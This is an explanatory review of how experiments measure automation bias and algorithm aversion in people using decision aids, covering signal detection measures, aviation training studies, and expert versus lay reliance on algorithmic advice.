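# Automation bias and algorithm aversion in trained and general-public samples: what training can and cannot change

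## The two errors and how experiments measure them

Many people now make decisions with the help of decision-support systems, which are software that recommends or ranks options while a person makes the decision. For example, a radiologist reads a scan that software has already marked, or an intelligence analyst looks at an object that an algorithm has labelled as a hostile vehicle. Users of these systems can make two opposite errors. Automation bias means relying on an automated output more than its accuracy warrants. Algorithm aversion means rejecting or discounting algorithmic advice that is at least as good as the alternative.

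Armed forces, hospitals and regulators often propose training operators to reduce both automation bias and algorithm aversion. Whether training appears to reduce either error in an experiment depends to a surprising degree on what researchers count and what they divide it by.

### The terms

Automation bias takes two forms. A commission error is acting on wrong automated advice, as when a nurse gives the dose that the software recommends although the patient's chart rules it out. An omission error is failing to act because the automation gave no alert, as when a nurse misses a falling pulse because the monitor did not sound an alarm. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), which compares West Point cadets with the general public, uses the same division. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) traces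 the idea of two opposite failures, overreliance and underreliance, to a 1997 typology by Parasuraman and Riley, who called them "misuse" and "disuse". Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey wrote of "algorithm aversion" in 2015.

Calibrated trust lies between the two errors. Here it means reliance that rises and falls with the accuracy of the advice in each case. The term is slightly misleading because people can rely on advice from a source they distrust. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) follows earlier automation research in treating trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. A customer may distrust a bank adviser, for example, and still conclude that the advice is the best option available. Questionnaires about trust are therefore a poor substitute for observing what people do. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a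 review of 22 experimental studies, notes that people can report high trust in a system simply because it agrees with them.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, to which more than 100 experts contributed, concludes that automation bias persists with new AI tools and that evidence of it in work with generative AI has grown since January 2025 (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026). It cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants did an annotation task with AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra effort, or when they held more favourable attitudes to AI. The size of the bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result. Long-term studies of sustained chatbot use are still scarce.

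### A first answer, advice, a final answer

Most experiments on appropriate reliance now use the same procedure. The participant studies a case and answers, sees the aid's advice, and then keeps or changes the answer. Psychologists developed this procedure, which they call the judge-advisor system, for research on human advice. Raees and Papangelis found it, or a variant with more steps, in 20 of the 22 studies they examined.

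Researchers need a person's first answer to tell whether someone who ends up agreeing with the machine followed it or would have reached the same answer alone. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo et al., 2024) also uses the person's own prediction to calculate a benchmark, which is how well the person and machine would have done if both sources of information had been combined in the best possible way.

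When the advice contradicts the first answer, a two-choice task leaves four possible outcomes:

| | Person switches to the advice | Person keeps the first answer |
|---|---|---|
| **The advice is right** | Correct use | Algorithm aversion |
| **The advice is wrong** | Automation bias (a commission error) | Correct rejection |

Many papers report these cells as two rates. When advice contradicts a person's first answer, relative AI reliance is the share of correct advice the person adopts, and relative self-reliance is the share of wrong advice the person rejects. The label "algorithm aversion" may not fit everyone who keeps a wrong first answer, because a person may do so out of confidence in it, without distrusting the machine. Kahn and colleagues concede this about their own measure.

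The table leaves out every case in which the advice confirms the first answer. Schemmer and colleagues argue for this exclusion because, when the first answer, the advice and the final answer are all the same, no observer can tell whether the person relied on the machine or on their own judgement. They also see an ethical difference between talking a competent person out of a correct decision and merely confirming a mistake.

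This procedure cannot measure omission errors, because a trial without advice gives participants nothing to revise. It also requires them to answer before they see the machine's answer, which many real operators never do. An operator whose screen already labels the target may well be easier to sway than the laboratory participants were.

Chatbots, which run on large language models (LLMs), AI systems that produce text in response to text, fit the script even less well. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that a conversation with a chatbot has no single moment of advice, that an answer can be partly right, and that many questions people ask chatbots have no agreed right answer. For numerical estimates, researchers can instead use a graded measure, the weight of advice, which is the share of the distance a person moves from their first estimate towards the advice. Someone who guesses 100, reads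 advice of 160 and settles on 130 has moved halfway, a weight of 0.5.

### One hundred cases

Suppose a person classifies 100 aircraft as friendly or hostile and, working alone, gets 70% right. The aid gets 90% right, and its mistakes are independent of the person's. Both are right on 63 aircraft and both are wrong on 3. Because there are only two possible answers, they agree on all 66. They disagree on the other 34, and the aid is right on 27 of those and the person on 7.

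Only those 34 cases are open to influence. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, give the general formula, on the assumption that nobody abandons an answer that the advice has just confirmed:

accuracy = pq + p(1 − q)(1 − F) + (1 − p)qH

Here p is the person's accuracy without the aid, and q is the aid's accuracy. When the aid contradicts the person, H is the share of its correct advice that the person follows, and F is the share of its wrong advice that the person follows. The table below applies the formula to several ways of responding to the aid's advice.

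| What the person does with contradicting advice | Right advice followed (of 27) | Wrong advice followed (of 7) | Correct answers (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows | 27 | 7 | 90 |
| Never follows | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| Follows half, at random | 13.5 | 3.5 | 80 |
| Follows a fifth, at random | 5.4 | 1.4 | 74 |
| Follows 80% of the right and 20% of the wrong | 21.6 | 1.4 | 90.2 |
| Follows all of the right and half of the wrong | 27 | 3.5 | 93.5 |

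Using the wrong denominator makes these rows misleading. The person who always follows makes 7 commission errors, which is only 7% of all trials but 100% of the commission errors that the task allowed.

A common older method counts a person as over-reliant whenever the advice and the final answer are both wrong. Ten of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed use it. Suppose an aid gives wrong advice 10 times and right advice 90 times. If the person's initial answer was also wrong in 3 of the 10 cases, this method gives an over-reliance rate of 30% even if the person never followed the aid. The opposite mistake is to count every unchanged answer as a rejection of the advice. If the right advice matched the person's initial answer in 63 of the 90 cases, this would give an algorithm aversion rate of 70% for someone who always followed the aid.

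The switching rate is the share of trials in which a person changes their first answer after seeing advice, but studies use different denominators to calculate it. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) divides switches by the trials with initial disagreement, while other papers divide by all trials with advice. A person who initially disagrees with the advice on 34% of trials and always follows it scores 100% by the first method and 34% by the second.

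The phrase "less automation bias" can mean either general scepticism or better discrimination, the ability to tell right advice from wrong. In the example, suppose a warning about AI errors leads the person who follows half of all contradicting advice at random to follow only a fifth. Their commission error rate falls from 50% to 20%, which would count as a success in a study that tested only wrong advice. But their correct answers fall from 80 to 74, because the warning made them more sceptical of right and wrong advice alike. A person who follows 80% of the right advice and 20% of the wrong has the same 20% commission error rate but gives 90.2 correct answers, because they discriminate.

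You cannot distinguish the two errors from a switching rate, whatever its denominator. A person who accepts 17 of the 34 contradictions could finish with between 73 and 87 correct answers, depending on which 17 they accept. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) makes the general point that one overall rate of following advice is compatible with a range of final accuracies.

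A person who always follows the aid scores 90, almost as many as the fairly discerning person's 90.2, which complicates a simple story about human oversight. When the aid's advice differs from the person's own answer, the advice is right 27 times out of 34, so anyone unable to tell good advice from bad does best by accepting all of it. Schemmer and colleagues likewise say that if an aid's errors are random and leave no clue, a person should always follow it when it is better than they are on average, and never when it is worse. By that standard, making 7 commission errors by always following the aid does not necessarily show more reliance than its accuracy warrants. People can learn to tell good advice from bad only when some of the aid's errors are systematic.

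Scoring by accuracy also counts all errors equally, though in high-stakes work they seldom do equal harm. A person who cannot tell correct contradictions from incorrect ones would make 27 wrong rejections by refusing every contradiction and 7 wrong acceptances by accepting every one. Refusing is the better policy only if a wrong acceptance does nearly four times the harm of a wrong rejection. That may be true with weapons, but then the argument for scepticism has to be based on the harm that wrong acceptances do.

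### Sensitivity and response bias

Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that began with the problem of picking a faint signal out of noise, puts separate numbers on discrimination and scepticism. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, applied it to people who oversee AI, and Berger and colleagues adapted their approach to advice. Right advice plays the part of the signal and wrong advice the part of the noise. H becomes the hit rate and F the false-alarm rate, both over contradicting advice only. The two measures are:

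sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

response bias: c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes about 0.84 and 20% becomes about −0.84. Sensitivity is zero when a person follows right and wrong advice equally often, and grows as the gap between the two rates widens. Response bias, c, is a person's general tendency to reject advice (positive c) or accept it (negative c), whatever its quality.

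In the example, the warning moved c from 0 to 0.84 and left d′ at 0. The person who followed 80% of the right advice and 20% of the wrong advice has a d′ of 1.68 and a c of 0.

Rates of 0% and 100% are a problem because z is infinite there. A standard correction adds half a case to the count and one to the total, giving (hits + 0.5)/(N + 1). *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) uses it to measure how well people distinguish AI teammates from human ones. For the person who follows all 27 pieces of right advice and half of the wrong advice, the correction gives a d′ of about 2.1 and a c of about −1.05. In small samples, it can distort the result. The person who follows all the advice doesn't discriminate at all but gets a d′ of 0.57, because the correction lowers a rate based on 7 cases more than one based on 27. An experiment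 with only a handful of wrong-advice trials per participant can therefore produce a positive d′ for people who don't discriminate.

What do real people look like on these measures? Berger and colleagues pooled ten datasets with more than 41,000 judgements by 1,229 people, on tasks from skin cancer and colonoscopy to deepfakes and the prediction of rearrest. The aids were right 77% of the time. When right advice contradicted people, they adopted it in 34% of cases, and when wrong advice contradicted them, they rejected it in 80%. Those rates work out at a d′ of roughly 0.4 and a c of roughly 0.6, which means weak discrimination together with a marked reluctance to change one's mind. Right advice that people turned down cost them far more correct answers than wrong advice that they swallowed. (In four of the ten datasets nobody recorded both a first and a final answer from the same person,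 and the researchers inferred the switches by comparing people with and without advice.)

The same data suggest that the cases the aid gets wrong are often hard for people too, so it is optimistic to assume that human and machine errors are independent. In the disputed cases where the aid was wrong, a second person who hadn't seen the advice sided against the aid only 47% of the time.

A recent experiment shows how appropriate reliance can rise while d′ stays the same. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), natural-language explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But the effect of explanations on adherence did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice, so there is no sign that participants became better at telling them apart. When most advice is right, participants can raise this score just by accepting more advice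 overall.

### Comparing groups and randomising training

Twenty of the 22 studies in the review by Raees and Papangelis tested laypeople or crowd workers. Researchers who want to know about soldiers or physicians often have to compare an existing trained group with the public. A difference between the two is evidence about how the groups differ, but much weaker evidence about the effect of training, because people choose their professions, institutions select among them, and the groups may also differ in skill, country or the year of the test. The cadets whom Kahn and colleagues studied differed from the public sample in nationality, sex, survey year and accuracy in the practice rounds, as well as in military education. Statistical adjustment can account only for the differences that researchers measured, and its accuracy depends on how well they measured them.

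Skill is the most misleading of these, because it changes how many chances people have to make each error. Suppose one group is right 70% of the time alone and another 90%, and both use an aid that is right 90% of the time. Both groups follow a random half of the advice that contradicts them. Over 100 trials, the weaker group rejects correct advice 13.5 times and the stronger group 4.5 times. As a share of all trials, the skilled group looks a third as averse to algorithms, although both groups treat advice the same way. Dividing instead by the number of trials on which correct advice contradicted the person gives 50% for both groups. This correction is incomplete because skilled people and beginners disagree with the aid on different cases.

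Random assignment prevents selection bias. If a lottery decides who takes a course, the two groups otherwise differ only by chance, even in traits the researchers didn't think to measure. A later difference in reliance is then evidence about the course's effect.

To measure the effect of training, an experiment must randomly assign who receives it. A trial that gives every physician the same AI training and then randomises whether the advice contains mistakes measures how bad advice affects trained physicians. It cannot show what the training did, because it includes no untrained physicians. The test after training must also include both right and wrong advice. Otherwise, a course that only makes people more suspicious of all advice will appear to have taught them to tell right advice from wrong.

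### Three things called training

"Training" can mean skill in the task, knowledge about AI, or practice with a particular aid. A pilot or an officer usually has some of each, but there is no reason to expect each kind to have the same effect.

Skill in the task, such as recognising aircraft or reading scans, gives a person an independent way to check the machine and changes how much deference makes sense. If the person in the worked example is right 90% of the time instead of 70%, contradicting advice is right in only 9 cases out of 18, instead of 27 out of 34. To see whether skilled people handle advice better, Berger and colleagues sorted participants into high, middle and low performers in the five studies that tested the same people with and without advice. They found no systematic differences between high and low performers in sensitivity or response bias.

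AI literacy training covers how AI systems work, where they fail and how to check their output. Physicians received this kind of training in some of the medical trials. Bengio and colleagues list it among the proposed remedies for risks to human autonomy, but caution that its usefulness depends heavily on the task, the users and the setting. Ibrahim and colleagues also favour educating users, but expect diminishing returns where a system's design encourages overreliance. Teaching people that AI makes mistakes seems to teach scepticism. To improve discrimination, training has to teach them which answers to doubt or how to find out.

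Practice with a particular aid is the most direct way to learn where it fails, if its errors follow a pattern and someone later tells the user the right answer. But practice can also backfire. Kahn and colleagues quote a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which reported that people made significantly more automation bias errors with automation that was constantly highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. An operator who has worked for months with a very good system has mostly practised agreeing with it and has rarely had to catch an error.

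## Pilots and students with cockpit aids, and the first training against automation bias

### How aviation research arrived at the idea

Research on automation bias began with airliners. By the early 1990s, flight computers were calculating fuel-efficient routes and diagnosing faults as well as flying the aircraft. The aviation industry and its regulators had pushed for this automation because human error contributed to so many accidents. In *Automation*, the final report of a research programme with NASA's Ames Research Center, Skitka accepts that such aids are generally accurate but argues that they also create new kinds of human error.

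*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes an early demonstration of automation bias, a 1992 simulator study by Mosier and colleagues. During a simulated engine fire, a checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not burning. With an automated checklist, 75% of the pilots did so, compared with 25% with a traditional one.

Mosier and Skitka introduced the term "automation bias" in 1996. Researchers who studied people supervising automated processes were already examining complacency, which means monitoring or checking automation too little. The two ideas overlap, but automation bias shows up in the errors that follow rather than in the monitoring itself.

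### Students with and without an aid

An omission error looks much like ordinary inattention, so researchers needed to know whether people would have missed the same events without automation. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people who did a simulated flight task with and without a computerised aid. Skitka's report to NASA gives the details.

Eighty undergraduates each flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes on a desktop computer. They used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target, which took most of their attention. They also had to press a button whenever the aircraft passed a waypoint on a map or a gauge entered its red zone. There were 100 such events. For half of the students, a monitoring aid announced the events and recommended what to do.

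The aid failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction on six others, for instance by reporting that a gauge was in the red when it was not. The experimenters had told the students that the aid could fail in both ways and that the gauges and the map were always right. The students could therefore catch an error without any expertise by looking at another part of the same screen.

| Events | With the aid | Without the aid |
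|---|---|---|
| 88 that the aid handled correctly: correct responses | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 that the aid did not announce: events missed | 2.4 | 0.2 |
| 6 with a wrong instruction: instructions followed | 3.9 | no instructions |
| All 100: correct responses | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 3% of the same events, so general inattention can't explain the difference. Students with the aid also followed 65% of its wrong instructions, and only one student followed none of them.

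The paper's abstract reports that participants without the aid outperformed those who had it, which is true for the 12 events on which the aid failed. Over all 100 events, students with the aid gave five more correct responses, with about 11 more on the 88 events it handled correctly and about 6 fewer on the other 12. The aid was right 88% of the time. If people behaved the same way with a less reliable aid, the gains and losses would cancel out when it was right about 80% of the time. The experiment is therefore good evidence of automation bias, but it gives little reason to switch the aid off unless the events on which it fails matter much more than the others.

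The students relied on the aid too much even though they underestimated how accurate it was. On average they guessed that it announced 81% of events and that 82% of its instructions were right, when the true figure was 94% for both. Those who felt that the aid let them offload responsibility for the gauges and waypoints made more errors of both kinds.

### Professional pilots and a false fire alert

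Professional pilots might do better than undergraduates, who work for course credit and have little reason to care about an imaginary aircraft. In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues reported on pilots of "glass cockpit" aircraft, in which computer screens replace most of the dials. The pilots flew simulated flights in which they could make both omission and commission errors.

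In one scenario the automation falsely reported an engine fire. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), the pilots had been reminded of five other indicators of a real fire, yet virtually all of them shut down the engine. This may have been partly prudence, since an airliner can fly with one engine shut down, while ignoring a real fire could kill everyone on board. But that is a good reason to treat the alert as true only if the pilot has checked the other indicators and still cannot tell.

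Mosier and colleagues also found that pilots, when explaining their decisions, were likely to "remember" cues that had not been present. An operator who says after an incident that the other instruments confirmed the alert may be sincere but wrong, so interviews are a weak way to find out whether anyone checked.

According to Jovchevski and colleagues, the 1998 study found that experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors than inexperienced ones. This may be because they had long practice with systems that nearly always announced problems, but experienced pilots also tend to be older and to have trained on earlier aircraft. The study shows that professional training does not make people immune to automation bias. It cannot show whether pilots are more or less prone to it than students, because the two groups did different tasks.

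### Accountability

If people check too little because checking is a chore, making them answer for the result might help. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*, a NASA conference abstract, notes that social accountability had reduced many other cognitive biases and describes parallel studies with students and professional pilots. In the student experiment, published in 2000, participants who had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors.

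Among the pilots, the researchers' attempt to impose accountability had no significant effect, possibly because professional pilots already feel accountable. When Mosier and colleagues reanalysed the data, they found that pilots who reported feeling accountable for how they worked with the automation, regardless of what the experimenters had told them, double-checked it more often and made fewer errors. The researchers did not assign this feeling, so the finding does not show that instilling it through training would help. Conscientious pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check.

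### Instruction, prompts and a second crew member

The next experiment, which Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published in 2000, tested three remedies at once. Skitka's report again has the fuller account. The 144 students formed 48 solo "crews" and 48 crews of two. They did the same flight task, with an aid that failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions.

The researchers randomly varied the preparation. They told one group, as in earlier studies, that they could check the aid against the gauges and map. They told another that they must check every instruction. A third group also learned that people tend to over-rely on such aids (automation bias), what omission and commission errors are, and how to avoid them. For half of the crews, the word "Verify" appeared with every instruction from the aid.

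| Preparation | Wrong instructions followed (of 6) |
|---|---|
| "You can check" | 3.84 |
| "You must check" | 3.31 |
| "You must check", plus teaching about automation bias | 2.59 |

Teaching people about the bias cut commission errors by about a third compared with the usual instructions. The trained group still followed 43% of the aid's wrong instructions, even though they had learned about this mistake minutes earlier. Crews missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events, and neither the teaching nor any other remedy significantly changed these omission errors.

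The statistical evidence for the improvement is weaker than reported. The report gives an F statistic of 12.80, where F compares the differences between groups with the variation within them. The printed means and standard deviations, with 32 crews in each group, imply about 3.8. That still passes the usual threshold for significance, as does the difference between the top and bottom rows of the table. The difference between the bottom two rows does not, so it is uncertain whether the lesson about automation bias added anything to a firm order to check.

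The experiment also counted only the two kinds of error, so it does not show whether trained students became slower to act on correct instructions. This matters less here than in most settings, because anyone who looked at the gauge knew the right answer. An intelligence analyst who doubts a label on a blurred image has no comparable way to check it.

The "Verify" prompt made no difference, perhaps because it appeared with both right and wrong instructions and so did not indicate which ones to doubt. Adding a second crew member did not help either. The co-pilots shared responsibility for monitoring but also had 75 multiplication problems to work through, so the experiment tested a busy second person rather than a dedicated checker. Skitka mentions a companion simulation in which automation bias also persisted in two-person crews of professional pilots. That simulation included no pilots flying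 alone, so it could not measure the second pilot's effect.

### Letting trainees see the aid fail

All of these students had heard that the aid could fail. A research group in Berlin asked whether letting people experience a failure would help. Its experiments used a simulated spacecraft life-support system, with an aid that raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. Operators could check the diagnosis by clicking to reveal tank levels, flow rates and graphs.

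In the group's first training experiment, Manzey, Bahner and Hüper gave some trainees false diagnoses during practice and only warned others that failures might occur. Trainees who had received false diagnoses later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly. But *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, by Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, reports that they did not monitor the system more closely while the aid was indicating no faults. That paper's own 2008 experiment tested the reverse case.

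This time the failures in training were missed alarms. The researchers trained 24 engineering students, one of whom they later excluded, and warned all of them to cross-check the aid. For half of the students, the aid failed to detect two of the ten faults in training, and the experimenter told them afterwards how many faults they had caught. In the test, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then missed the tenth, as did 80% of the students who had only been warned and 18% of those who had also experienced missed alarms.

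Three faults later the aid missed another, and the difference had almost disappeared, with 22% of the warned group and 18% of the experienced group making an omission error. The warned group had apparently learned from a single failure during the test what the others learned in training. Such training therefore lets people experience their first failure where it can do no harm, which matters a good deal if the first real one could be fatal. However, the groups were tiny, and the percentages for the first miss correspond to about 8 people out of 10 and 2 out of 11.

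At the end of the test the aid gave a false diagnosis, and 74% of the students followed it, with no difference between the groups. Experience of missed alarms had reduced omission errors but not commission errors, the opposite of what verbal instruction did in the cockpit experiment. Bahner and colleagues conclude that training should include failures of every function of an aid. This is feasible for a simple alarm but harder for a system that can fail in ways its designers have not yet seen.

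A larger experiment found that exposure to a false diagnosis could reduce commission errors. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, in *Misuse of automation* (2010), assigned 88 engineering students to four groups. Half of the students received a false diagnosis from the aid at the start of the session. After 5 or 20 correct diagnoses, the aid gave everyone a false one. Nine of the 44 students who had not seen an earlier failure followed it (20%), compared with two of the 44 who had (5%).

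After the aid failed early in this experiment, students' trust ratings fell sharply and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. Their checking did not decline as their trust returned. They looked at 97% of the relevant information throughout, compared with 92% in the group that had seen no failure, and took no measurable extra time. This is encouraging, but the session lasted two and a half hours at most, and nobody tested the students again later.

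### Why people stop checking

Checking a reliable aid takes attention and rarely turns up an error. In the first student experiment, someone who checked every instruction would have found an error about once in 16 checks, and would have had to look away from the moving target each time. Unannounced events took more attention to catch, because only six occurred in about 67 minutes of flying and finding them meant scanning the gauges continuously. This may explain why teaching people about automation bias reduced only commission errors, since operators can use a wrong instruction as a cue for when and where to look, but have no such cue when the aid misses an event.

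Reichenbach and colleagues describe the process as a loop in which an operator checks a little less, nothing bad happens, and so the operator checks even less. A failure makes the operator check more, and this effect is stronger. Their own results fit only part of this account. People who saw 20 correct diagnoses in a row were no more likely to follow the false one than people who saw 5, though a longer run might have made a difference.

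A rival explanation is that people trust machines too much. Jovchevski and colleagues compare this with the attention account, and the two have different implications for training. If operators trust the aid too much, telling them how often it fails should help. If checking takes too much attention, operators may know the failure rate and still not look, and it would be better to make checking quicker or give them less to do. The students who underrated their aid and followed it anyway fit the attention account better. But divided attention cannot be the whole explanation because, as Jovchevski and colleagues note, Lyell and Coiera's review found automation bias in people who had only one task, such as reading a medical scan.

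Opening all the relevant information also does not always prevent automation bias. Of the 11 students in the 2010 experiment who followed the final false diagnosis, six had not opened all the information they needed, but five had. Four of those five could not correctly recall what they had seen, and three of the four remembered a normal nitrogen flow when the display had shown a much lower one. Only the fifth student knew that the evidence contradicted the aid and followed it anyway. A log of mouse clicks would have recorded a complete check in all five cases, so operators could obey a rule to open every display before approving a recommendation and still approve a wrong one.

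Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concludes that automation bias affects both novices and experts and "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". The experiments mostly support this if "prevented" means eliminated, but in randomised tests, instruction and exposure to failures each reduced a particular kind of error, over a few hours at most. The participants in those tests were students, and none of the experiments shows how much the same training would change a working pilot.

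### Recent evidence from aviation

Newer aviation research has mostly studied trust and use, without testing remedies. Hörhager (2025), in *Aircraft automation and human performance*, analysed 496 incidents from NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots generally rate automation positively, and accident rates are falling, but in critical situations automation can increase pilots' mental workload and reduce their awareness of what the aircraft is doing. Hörhager links overtrust to poor understanding of complex systems, which would support better technical training. Incident reports cannot test this link, because they leave out flights on which pilots with the same poor understanding had no trouble.

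In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, a US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory study, Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) measured behaviour directly in 17 Army aviators with an average of nearly 2,200 flight hours. In each of four trials of about five minutes, the aviators handled four tasks at once, including tracking a target and managing resources, and could hand any of them to automation. The automation was 70% reliable in two trials and 90% reliable in the other two.

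The aviators' stated trust in automation did not predict how much they used it. They used the 70% reliable version about as much as the 90% reliable version. They were more likely to accept a prompt to switch the automation on when their workload was high. Task scores were about one point higher for every additional 10% of the time the automation was in use, but the aviators did not report that it made the work easier.

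As in the older experiments, stated trust was a poor guide to behaviour, and people relied on automation when they were short of attention. The finding on reliability is only weak evidence that experienced military aviators fail to calibrate their trust. Five minutes may be too short to notice the difference between 70% and 90% reliability, and with 17 people a real effect could easily go undetected. Ranes and colleagues also measured how long the automation was on, not whether anyone made a mistake by following it. An aviator who used the less reliable version just as much but caught its errors would have been using it well.

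## How professional experts treat algorithmic advice

In the cockpit experiments, most of the errors came from following an aid or waiting for it. Psychologists who study forecasting have worried more that people will reject good advice from an algorithm. In 1954 Paul Meehl reviewed 20 studies in which statistical formulas predicted outcomes such as academic performance and parole violations more accurately than people did. The experts the formulas had outperformed were sceptical, and for decades the evidence that people distrust algorithms consisted mostly of anecdotes about this kind of scepticism.

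### Losing confidence after an error

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies with 2,367 participants. In the first, 361 people played the part of an admissions officer and forecast how well real MBA students had done. A statistical model made forecasts from the same information. The researchers first randomly assigned participants to see 15 of the model's forecasts alongside the true results, make 15 forecasts of their own and get feedback, do both, or do neither. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their bonus for ten more students.

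The model was the better choice in every study. People's errors were 15–29% larger than the model's in the MBA task and 90–97% larger in a second task, ranking US states by number of airline passengers. Yet in all four studies that varied what people saw beforehand, those who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it. The 741 participants who saw both sets of forecasts were among the least likely to bet on the model, even though 83% of them saw it do better than the human.

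People seem to forgive their own mistakes more easily than a machine's. In the first study, average confidence in the model was 3.04 on a five-point scale among people who had seen no forecasts and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model's. Seeing their own errors, which were larger than the model's, did not significantly reduce people's confidence in themselves. The effect also appeared when the alternative to the model was a stranger's forecasts, so vanity can't be the whole explanation.

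All of this evidence came from people in their early twenties tested at a university laboratory and workers from an online marketplace, not from professionals.

### Letting people adjust the forecast

In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), the same researchers tested whether people would be more willing to use a model if they could adjust its forecasts. They told 288 people that the model's forecasts of school students' mathematics results were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. When people had to accept the forecasts unchanged, 32% chose the model, compared with 76% when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles. In a later study, the size of the permitted adjustment made little difference: 71% chose the model when they could adjust its forecasts by up to 10 percentiles, 68% when they could adjust them by up to 2, and 47% when they could not adjust them at all.

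Allowing small adjustments also improved accuracy, mainly because more people used the model and then stayed close to its forecasts. Letting people change ten of the model's 20 airline forecasts by any amount made them more willing to use it, and 77% chose it. But they did not learn which forecasts to change, and they were no more accurate than people who could only use the model unchanged or not at all.

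In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025) replicated the main result in a preregistered study of 280 participants, who forecast hourly bicycle rentals. Among participants who could not adjust the model, 51% chose to use it, compared with 74% of those who could adjust it slightly.

They also showed some participants charts of how the model used the weather and the time of day. This made little difference, with 64% choosing the model after seeing the charts and 60% without them. The result is mildly discouraging for training that explains how an algorithm works. But participants saw the charts only once, and Bohlen and colleagues calculate that they would have needed about 1,300 people to detect an effect on accuracy as small as the one they observed. Their study also did not test the 2015 finding, since participants knew the model's average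 error but had not watched it make mistakes before choosing.

### How common aversion is

Recent meta-analyses suggest that algorithm aversion is real but modest on average. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 effects from 76,142 participants and found an average resistance to AI of about a fifth of a standard deviation. Resistance varied with the kind of AI and the domain, and the researchers argue that it is often an artefact of how studies are run. They report in the meta-analysis's online repository that the effects shrink as studies become more realistic.

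Other reviews also find that the setting matters. MIT Sloan (2025) describes a meta-analysis in *Psychological Bulletin* on why people often prefer a human decision even when AI performs better, yet readily use AI for tasks such as forecasting stock trends. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* reports that people favour human advice when they must decide whether to follow it, but not when they only evaluate it. *Interaction Context is Key* (2025) pooled 32 experiments on reducing algorithm aversion and found a modest overall effect size of 0.23.

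Much of this research concerns consumers, who may have little in common with an intelligence analyst or a physician.

### National security professionals

To compare how much people use advice from different sources, researchers often measure the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If someone guesses that a man in a photograph weighs 143 pounds and then reads advice of 163, a final estimate of 149 gives the advice a weight of 0.30, and one of 152 gives it a weight of 0.45.

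In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) gave 202 people the same almost exactly correct advice, labelled as coming from either other people or an algorithm. Participants gave it an average weight of 0.30 when it was attributed to other people and 0.45 when it was attributed to an algorithm. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* reports average weights of 0.32, 0.37 and 0.48 for advisers whose descriptions suggest low, neutral and high quality. Attributing the advice to an algorithm therefore seems to have had much the same effect as describing an adviser as high quality.

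This preference for algorithms is consistent with the 2015 studies. Logg and colleagues point out that participants who had not yet seen the model's results either preferred it or were indifferent, although later papers often cite the studies as evidence of a general dislike of algorithms. When Logg and colleagues reused the airline task without information about past performance, 66% of people chose the model over their own estimate.

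People can also prefer an algorithm's advice to a person's and still show algorithm aversion by using it too little. In a further experiment, Logg and colleagues told participants that an algorithm had drawn on the estimates of 314 other people. By the researchers' benchmark, participants should have replaced their own guess with the algorithm's, but they gave it an average weight of only 0.34. They gave even less weight, 0.24, to the advice of one randomly chosen person.

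The fourth experiment compared 301 online workers with 70 US national security professionals, most of them government employees or contractors. Everyone estimated the weight of the man in the photograph and the probability of three events: that Tesla would deliver more than 80,000 electric cars in 2016, that a North American or European government would impose sanctions over a cyberattack or cyber espionage by the end of that year, and that the United Kingdom would formally begin leaving the European Union before July 2017. They then saw advice labelled as human or algorithmic and could revise their answers.

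The online workers gave more weight to advice labelled as algorithmic. The professionals gave little weight to advice with either label, below the 0.30 typical of earlier research. Since they discounted advice from people as well as from algorithms, their behaviour looks more like confidence in their own judgement than dislike of machines.

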